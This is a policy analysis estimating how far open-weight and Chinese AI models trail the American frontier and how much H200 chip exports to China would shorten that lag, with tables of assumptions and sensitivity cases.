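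The most recent estimate of the lag in time is from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which compares open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with earlier proprietary ones. On 3 December he put K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. According to EconoTimes, these figures are based on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. On the ECI, Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed by four months on average since January 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports the same figure from Mozilla. The lag is longer in cybersecurity, where Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matches the scores that the best closed models reached six to seven months earlier.

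| Model | Measure | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | ECI | 7.5–8.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Tests that DeepSeek chose | about 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI's tests | about 8 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2–1.6 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | ECI | 4.4–5.3 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | ECI, forward-looking | 7–12 |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6–7 |
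| Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3 |

### Unreleased models and release delays

These figures all use public release dates, but Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview six weeks before selected partners did. Counting from that earlier date lengthens scaling01's forward-looking lag for Chinese developers as a whole from 11 months to more than 12. It doesn't change K3's backward-looking lag, because K3 scored well below Mythos.

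Release delays affect the backward-looking lag only when they differ between the two countries. If an American company tests a model for two months before releasing it and a Chinese company does so for one, the true lag is a month longer than the public one. scaling01 thinks more thorough safety testing by American companies may add about a month.

Claude Fable 5.2 widened the gap in points when it came out, but it did not change the date when American models had passed K3.1 Pro's level, so the backward-looking lag stayed the same.

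### Prediction against record

Seven months of frontier progress at 12.6-fold a year equals a factor of 12.6^(7/12), or 4.4. Chinese developers have therefore performed as if American developers had 4.4 times as much compute. If the real gap is tenfold, the lag leaves a factor of about 2.3 unexplained. That factor depends on the growth rate, which analysts know only roughly.

| Yearly growth in the frontier's effective compute | Lag predicted from a tenfold gap | Gap implied by a seven-month lag | Missing factor |
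|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2× (algorithms do not spread) | 19.3 months | 2.3× | 4.3 |
| 12.6× | 10.9 months | 4.4× | 2.3 |
| 15× | 10.2 months | 4.9× | 2.1 |
| 30× | 8.1 months | 7.3× | 1.4 |
| 50× | 7.1 months | 9.8× | 1.0 |

The bottom row, which combines fivefold growth in compute with a guess of tenfold growth in efficiency from Epoch AI's newsletter, leaves no gap between the predicted and measured lags. But a single measured lag can't confirm both the compute gap and the growth rate, because an error in one can hide an error in the other. The measured lag is evidence against the top row. For that row to be right, the compute disadvantage of a follower that had to invent everything itself would have to be less than a quarter of the presumed one, and no estimate of China's chips puts it that low.

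### What could supply the missing factor

Uncounted chips could explain nearly all of the difference between the predicted and measured lags. Epoch AI's figures for shares of the world's AI compute imply a 7.2-fold gap instead of a tenfold one, before counting the chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. ChinaTalk's median estimate for those is about one million H100-equivalents. Adding them to the roughly two million inside China cuts the gap to 4.8-fold, for which the formula predicts a lag of 7.4 months. ChinaTalk's range for the rented chips is so wide, however, that the close match to the measured lag could be partly coincidence.

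Concentrating chips would narrow the compute gap between companies even if the gap between countries stayed wide. Epoch AI's speculative estimates of training compute are 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5 and 1.5 × 10²⁵ for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, a ratio of 4.4. But Kimi K2 Thinking, which scored about the same as Qwen3-Max, used one-sixteenth as much training compute as GPT-5. Evidence on how Chinese companies divide their chips would be more informative than estimates of single runs, but only MiniMax and Z.ai have published it.

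Distillation could supply the whole factor if it saves several times the compute, as the limited experiments suggest. Lennart Heim, a compute researcher formerly at RAND, would expect a bigger gap without it (Ostrovsky 2026, *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI*). The best evidence comes from subjects in which American companies block requests, such as writing working attacks on software, because a follower can't train on answers it never receives.

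*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests by the British and American governments with the American models' safeguards switched off. K3 never gained full control of the target program in 41 attempts to exploit known flaws, while the most capable models did so 20 times on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

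Open-weight models are also two to three months further behind on Epoch AI's cyber index than on its general one. At 12.6-fold growth a year, those extra months equal a factor of 1.5 to 1.9 in compute. scaling01 adds that an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, performed like Claude Opus 4.5 on British cyber tests, but on Z.ai's own coding benchmarks it was close to Opus 4.8, which is six months newer than Opus 4.5.

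This is suggestive, but American companies may simply train harder on cybersecurity. Later Chinese models will also make the comparison less useful. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write exploits before publishing its weights.

A crude natural experiment points the other way. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* ("After two quiet months for Chinese models, did Kimi K3.1 Pro save face?"), 佘 (2026) writes that Chinese flagship releases dried up just after American companies tightened their defences against distillation. Many observers took this as proof that Chinese models depended on distillation, but Moonshot then released K3.1 Pro. The company credits original changes to K3's architecture and denies that the model copies others. One release is weak evidence, though, since Moonshot could have reused outputs it gathered earlier.

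**Flattering benchmarks** account for some of the rest. DeepSeek's and CAISI's assessments of V4 differ by six months, which equals a factor of 3.5 in compute, more than the entire missing factor. The ECI's error should be much smaller because developers don't choose its tests. If the true lag is eight months, as CAISI estimates, the missing factor falls from 2.3 to 1.9.

Together, a 4.8-fold gap in chips and a threefold compute saving from distillation would leave a lag of only 2.2 months, far less than the measured lag. Something else must also be holding Chinese developers back, such as slow diffusion of the leaders' methods, which adds 2.6 months to the lag for every six months of delay, or poor performance from Huawei's chips. Attributing the missing factor to one explanation requires explaining why the others don't apply.

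### Whether the lag followed the compute gap

The formula also predicts how the lag changes, which is a harder test. In a snapshot from January 2025, Epoch AI found that the training compute of the ten largest Chinese language models had grown 2.9-fold a year since late 2021, compared with 4.8-fold elsewhere. At that rate, Chinese models would take two years to reach the level other countries' models had at the time. By the formula, this difference in growth should lengthen the lag by about 2.4 months a year. Another fit to the same data gives growth of 3.5-fold and 4.3-fold a year, which should lengthen the lag by about one month a year.

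The lag did not lengthen. The Decoder reports that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open models were six to ten months behind in cybersecurity at the start of 2025, and four to seven months behind in a later analysis. In 2026 the gap between the two countries' chip stocks seems to have widened, yet K3 and K3.1 Pro trailed the frontier by less than the seven-month average.

Epoch AI has a different explanation for the steady lag. It weakly guesses that the gap in total compute, as opposed to the compute used in single training runs, has barely changed. It points out that the largest runs are a poor guide, since xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. Tang Jie, who leads Z.ai, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may actually be widening.

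The lag may also have held steady because the compute gap widened while frontier progress sped up. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. If the frontier's effective compute was growing that much faster, the compute gap could have widened a good deal without lengthening the lag. But to keep the lag at exactly seven months, the effective-compute gap would have had to grow from 4.4-fold to about 17-fold, which is more than any chip count supports. Some of the acceleration must have come from getting more capability out of each unit of effective compute, which does not change the lag in months.

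At the pace since September 2024, a steady seven-month lag equals about eight points on the ECI, compared with roughly four before the acceleration. In 2026, open-weight models have trailed the frontier by an average of four months, also with an average gap of eight points. That implies the frontier is advancing at about 24 points a year, well above the trend of 14 since September 2024.

The lag may be steady because it is set by the time copying takes, which would be a problem for the method. The compute gap could then widen or narrow within limits without changing the lag, and an infusion would gain less time than the formula gives. With an average lag of seven months and about three months needed to distil a released model, 3.5 times the compute could gain at most four months through distillation, not 5.9. To gain the rest, the buyer would have to train equally good models without distillation.

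### How much of the lag compute explains

The persistence of America's lead is the strongest argument that compute explains the lag. No Chinese model has led the ECI in almost four years, despite abundant talent and openly published methods. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told Ostrovsky that compute is arguably the biggest single driver of progress, and the article quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, saying in 2024 that his company's problem was bans on advanced chips, never money. K3.1 Pro also fits this explanation. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes it as a further-trained version of K3, and according to Maier, Moonshot improved it with substantially more compute for reinforcement learning.

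The argument that compute explains little of the lag starts with comparisons of individual models. Grok 3 used about 97 times as much training compute as DeepSeek-V3.1, and the two score the same on the ECI, although DeepSeek had six more months to learn from others. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, both from the summer of 2025, used nearly equal compute, but Alibaba's model scored 5.6 points higher, equivalent to almost five months of frontier progress. OpenAI may not have put its best methods into a model it gave away, but Alibaba was still at least as efficient at that scale, whether through its own ideas, distillation or tuning to tests. On scaling01's reading of the Artificial Analysis index in July, Google had fallen behind the best Chinese models despite having far more chips than any Chinese developer.

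Heim's 2025 paper *Chinese AI Will Match America's* explains this as RAND does: a chip shortage limits how many models a country can build and run more than it limits how good its best model can be. Heim expected China to match American models within the year. DeepSeek-V3.2 was still more than seven months behind in December 2025, so the shortage seems to have held back individual models too.

On balance, compute explains the direction of the lag, and its size to within a factor of about two. It does not explain well why the lag is four months in one season and eight in another, and most chip sales would change the lag by amounts on that scale.

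The November rule on foreign data centres may provide the cleanest test so far. On 28 November EconoTimes reported that American limits on advanced computing could delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5, expected that month, into 2027, and could stretch the time between Moonshot's releases from six months to 12 or more. If Chinese firms lost all their rented chips, the compute gap would go back from 4.8-fold to 7.2-fold, and the formula predicts that the lag would grow by about two months. A year without a new flagship would add much more than two months to the lag measured just before the next launch, so the test will need trend lines fitted to several models from each country.

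## A full estimate for the H200 sales, with each assumption varied

If China received every H200 that the January 2026 rule allows, a leading Chinese developer would gain about 1.4 months of frontier progress. Other defensible assumptions give estimates from three days to more than six months.

### The inputs

The chip count comes from *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that favours the controls. The paper estimates that Nvidia has sold about two million H200s, 85% of them to American users. The rule lets China buy half as many as Americans have. Including AMD's comparable chip, China could buy about 890,000 chips.

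The developer in this example is about the size of DeepSeek. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts DeepSeek's share of the world's advanced chips at barely 1% and China's at 15%, so the developer has about a fifteenth of China's stock. The table labels an input "estimated" if an analyst inferred it from data and "assumed" if there is little direct evidence for it.

| Input | Value | Status | Basis |
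|---|---|---|---|
| H200s sold to China | 890,000 | Estimated | Half of past American purchases |
| Processing power of an H200 | 1 H100 | Measured | Chip specifications |
| China's other chips, end of 2026 | 4.16 million H100-equivalents | Estimated | All supply routes to 2025, plus Huawei's output and smuggling in 2026 |
| Developer's share of those chips | 1/15 | Estimated | DeepSeek's share in 2024 |
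| Developer's share of the H200s | 1/10 | Assumed | Ten approved buyers, equal shares |
| Share of its other chips in R&D | 1/2 | Assumed | OpenAI's split in 2025 |
| Share of its H200s in R&D | 3/4 | Assumed | Beijing's preference for training |
| Source of its algorithms | The leading developers | Assumed | Fast diffusion |
| Growth of frontier compute | 5× a year | Estimated | Trend in large training runs |
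| Growth of frontier efficiency | 6× a year | Estimated | Benchmark scores at constant compute |

Only the chip's processing power has been measured. The two growth rates multiply to 30-fold growth a year, twice the rate Greenblatt estimated in 2025, which now looks too low.

### The arithmetic

1. The developer receives 890,000 / 10 = 89,000 H200s.
2. Without them it would have 4,160,000 / 15 = 277,000 H100-equivalents.
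3. Half of those, 139,000, would do R&D.
4. Three-quarters of the H200s, 66,750, join them.
5. The compute multiplier for R&D is 1 + 66,750 / 139,000 = 1.48.
6. The gain is 12 × ln 1.48 / ln 30 = 12 × 0.392 / 3.40, or 1.4 months.

For China as a whole, the multiplier is 1 + 890,000 / 4,160,000 = 1.21, which gives 0.7 months of progress. The developer gains twice as much because it gets a larger share of the H200s than it has of China's other chips, and because it uses a larger fraction of them for R&D than it does of its existing chips. If it split the new chips between research and customers as it splits its existing ones, it would gain 1.0 months.

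IAPS estimates that the same sale would be an increase of more than 250% over a 2026 baseline, which gives 4.4 months at the same growth rate. Most of the difference comes from using one year's additions as the baseline.

### Varying one input at a time

Each row changes one input and keeps the others at their central values. The inputs that move the answer most come first.

| Input | Low assumption | Months | High assumption | Months |
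|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200s delivered to China | 89,000, roughly the deliveries so far | 0.2 | 2.3 million, if Washington licenses every newly allowed chip type | 2.9 |
| H200s reaching the developer | 44,500 | 0.8 | 280,000 | 3.3 |
| Distillation | Copying time already sets the developer's lag | 0 | More compute also makes distillation work better | 1.8 |
| Source of algorithms | Leading developers | 1.4 | The developer's own experiments | 2.9 |
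| Frontier growth a year | 250-fold | 0.9 | 10-fold | 2.0 |
| Repetition, two years after the first delivery | One-off sale | 0.7 | The same sale every year | 1.7 |
| H200s used for R&D | Half | 1.0 | All | 1.7 |
| China's other chips | 6.16 million | 1.0 | 3.16 million | 1.7 |
| Effect on smuggling | Legal sales end it | 0.7 | None | 1.4 |

The first assumption to vary is the number of chips delivered, because two governments control it. AsiaOne reports that Nvidia made $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to 25 October. That is equivalent to about 89,000 H200s at around $27,000 each, the price that *US Approves Nvidia H200 GPU Sales to China with Conditions* gives, citing Reuters. The higher prices that IFP collected imply 60,000 or fewer. If ten buyers shared 89,000 chips equally, each would have just under 9,000, close to the 10,000 that AsiaOne reports several large internet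 companies had each obtained. At the high end, CNAS calculates that China could import the equivalent of 2.3 million H200s if officials licensed every type of chip the rule now allows.

A developer's share of the chips matters almost as much. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) gives the American limit as up to 100,000 chips per company. The high value, 280,000, is IAPS's figure for how many chips DeepSeek would need to match xAI's Colossus 2. Reaching it would require a looser limit or transfers inside China. The low value allows for companies that use their chips for other things. Epoch AI notes that much of Google's compute is unavailable to Google DeepMind because Google rents it out or uses it elsewhere, and Alibaba and Tencent also run cloud businesses.

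If one developer got all 890,000 H200s, it would gain 6.2 months. CNAS in effect assumes this when it compares the full cap with all the compute OpenAI had in late 2025 and says the cap is enough to train models that match or exceed the current American frontier. Ten companies with 89,000 chips each could not train such models.

Pooling the chips already in China would help a project more than the imports would. A project that went from a fifteenth to two-thirds of China's stock would have ten times the compute, equivalent to 8.1 months of progress, before any H200s arrived. If it then received two-thirds of the H200s, they would add only 1.0 months, because it would already have so much compute. Whether China can concentrate its chips is therefore a separate question from how much a sale adds.

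Distillation is the only input in the table that can reduce the gain to zero. That happens if the developer is already about three months behind and can't collect and train on a leader's answers any faster. By Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind in early December, so this may already be true of the best Chinese models. The high value assumes the gain from distillation grows with compute as in the earlier example, where 3.5 times the compute raised the distillation multiplier from two to three.

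Home-grown algorithms would double the value of the chips, but only after years of continued sales. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* gives a reason to prefer the lower estimate. It checks how many known innovations researchers could have developed under various limits on compute, and concludes that rival states probably already have enough hardware for current algorithmic research. But the paper covers only known innovations, not methods that nobody has found for lack of compute, so the chips may still speed up research somewhat.

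The range for frontier growth combines fivefold compute growth with Epoch AI's 80% interval for software growth, twofold to 50-fold. The calculation for repeated sales uses 1.5-fold annual growth in the developer's other chips. A single delivery gives a gain of 1.0 months after one year and 0.7 after two. If the same number of chips arrived every year, the gain would rise to about 1.7 months and still be 1.6 after three years. Under the current rule, the single-delivery path is more likely because the cap has nearly stopped growing.

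China's existing stock is near the bottom of the ranking, although it is one of the hardest inputs to estimate. The low and high values add 1.36 million H100-equivalents for 2026 to ChinaTalk's range of 1.8 to 4.8 million for the end of 2025. The recorded part, which leaves out smuggled and rented chips, is more certain. Epoch AI finds that alleged diversions of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents equal a quarter of the compute China imported legally or made itself. This implies about 1.2 million for the recorded part, compared with ChinaTalk's 1.36 million.

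A reader's comment on ChinaTalk's article cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOP/s at the end of 2025, where one petaFLOP/s is 10¹⁵ operations a second. If that figure is for 16-bit calculations, which an H100 does half as fast as 8-bit ones, it equals 1.6 million H100s. ChinaTalk counts 1.8 million inside China, including smuggled chips. Leaving out all smuggled and rented chips would raise the estimated gain from 1.4 months to 2.3.

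Uncertainty about Huawei's output matters even less. Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, note that the Trump administration thought Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. Even if all the disputed chips were Ascend 910Cs, Huawei's best, they would equal about 460,000 H100-equivalents. Removing that many from China's stock raises the estimate from 1.4 months to 1.5.

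The ranking of the assumptions depends on the range given to each. If Beijing and Washington announced a firm number of chips, the uncertainty about deliveries would disappear, and the developer's share and distillation would affect the estimate most.

### Low, central and high cases

Setting every input to its extreme gives a range too wide to be useful. The gain is more than 15 months with the high values for deliveries, the developer's share, R&D, China's stock and algorithms, but less than a day with the low values for those inputs and for frontier growth, even before counting distillation.

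Such combinations are very unlikely. If each of the five high values had a one-in-ten chance of being right and the errors were independent, the chance of all five being right would be one in 100,000. Some of the assumptions also conflict. The 15-month figure requires one developer to receive over 700,000 H200s, seven times the licence limit. It combines the largest sales, which need lenient US export policy, with a small Chinese stock of chips, which suggests strict enforcement against smuggling and chip rental. It also counts the full benefit of home-grown algorithms, which takes years to arrive, even though a one-off shipment would lose value over that time.

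The errors aren't fully independent, however. If Beijing decided to favour one national project, it might both admit more chips and send that project a larger share of them. The table therefore uses three internally consistent sets of assumptions. In each, the developer has 277,000 other H100-equivalents, half of them used for R&D.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200s delivered to China | 89,000 | 890,000 | 890,000 a year |
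| H200s reaching the developer | 8,900 | 89,000 | 280,000 a year |
| Share of these in R&D | Half | Three-quarters | All |
| Algorithms | From leading developers | From leading developers | Half of progress depends on its own compute growth |
| Frontier growth a year | 44-fold | 30-fold | 15-fold |
| R&D compute multiplier | 1.03 | 1.48 | 3.0 |
| Gain | 0.1 months | 1.4 months | 6.6 months |

The low case is close to what had happened by December 2026 and has the frontier moving 1.4 times as fast as before, which is METR's estimate for all developers. The gain is about three days. If Beijing approved 200,000 chips in total, the upper end of what The Information reported in July, the gain at the central growth rate would be about 11 days.

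The central case assumes that Beijing admits every chip the rule allows. The high case also assumes that Washington raises the limit per buyer almost threefold and renews the cap every year. In the high case, the developer gains 4.9 of the 6.6 months on the day of the first delivery and the rest over several years, as its extra experiments produce better methods.

### What 1.4 months means

The 1.4 months measure an increase in potential. The developer's next model would not necessarily come out six weeks earlier, and the gain would not be visible in benchmark scores, because release dates cause larger swings in the measured lag. Even with the H200s, the developer would have only about 366,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a fifth of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

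The figure assumes that the chips start work on the day they arrive. In practice, the buyer needs buildings, power and network equipment, and then has to train a model. If installation took six months, the gain would shrink from 1.4 months to 1.2 because the developer's other supply would grow in the meantime. Adding a three-month training run would reduce the gain to 1.1 months, and both delays would also postpone it.

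Any loss to American developers is separate. If memory is scarce and each exported H200 takes 1.7 times its processing power away from American buyers, exporting 890,000 H200s would slow the United States by about 0.2 months. CNAS thinks exporters can't credibly certify that there is no such loss, since the chief executive of TSMC, which makes the chips, has said that its advanced capacity is about three times short of demand.

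The estimate leaves out the benefit of the quarter of the chips that serve users. Across all ten buyers, that is about 220,000 H200s, enough to serve about 250 million people at OpenAI's 2025 ratio of users to chips. It also leaves out military use. An army could benefit from running more copies of an existing model even if no Chinese developer moved closer to the frontier. A study by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cited by CNAS, found that nearly three-quarters of the organisations that had won several AI contracts from the Chinese military were civilian firms with no declared state ownership.

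### Other published estimates

Nobody appears to have published a full calculation from H200 sales to months of model progress. The published figures that give a length of time measure something else or skip most of the steps.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*, argues that the sales may bridge a gap of almost two years, the time until Huawei plans to release a comparable chip at the end of 2027. McGuire's boost of two to three years is also measured in chip progress. Neither figure accounts for how a developer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, or how its lag depends on its total stock of chips.

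Astral Codex Ten comes closest to a full estimate, though for the more powerful B30A. Alexander writes that allowing sales would cut the American compute advantage from between 10 and 30 times to about two times. His rule of thumb is that ten times the compute equals one to two years of progress, so a fall from ten to two equals eight to 17 months. At 30-fold annual growth, it equals 5.7 months. Both estimates are too high for a single developer's gain, because the twofold advantage comes from IFP's comparison of only the chips made in 2026. Alexander also treats each country's compute as a single pool and doesn't adjust for chips that serve customers.

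Estimates based on one year's supply also depend heavily on the forecast for Huawei's output. IFP puts the chips allowed under the rule at about four times what China could make in 2026, and CNAS puts them at over twice. Under Epoch AI's later forecast for Huawei, the two amounts are about equal. Dividing by domestic output alone would give about 5.7 months with IFP's figure, 4.2 with CNAS's and 2.5 with Epoch AI's. Measured against the whole stock, with the same inputs as in the central case, the estimate changes only from 1.6 months with IFP's figure for domestic output to 1.4 with Epoch AI's.

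Phillips-Robins and Tan put the ratio of American to Chinese compute at between 9 and 12 to 1. They would let it fall to 8 or 9 to 1, and they consider the present rule too generous because it could allow as many as two million sales. If the ratio is 10 to 1 and China has 4.16 million H100-equivalents, selling two million H200s would lower the ratio to 6.8 to 1. Selling CNAS's figure of 890,000 would lower it to 8.2 to 1, which is within the range they would accept. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, wants sales to stop whenever the ratio drops below 10 to 1, which would rule out almost any sale if the ratio is 10 to 1 now.
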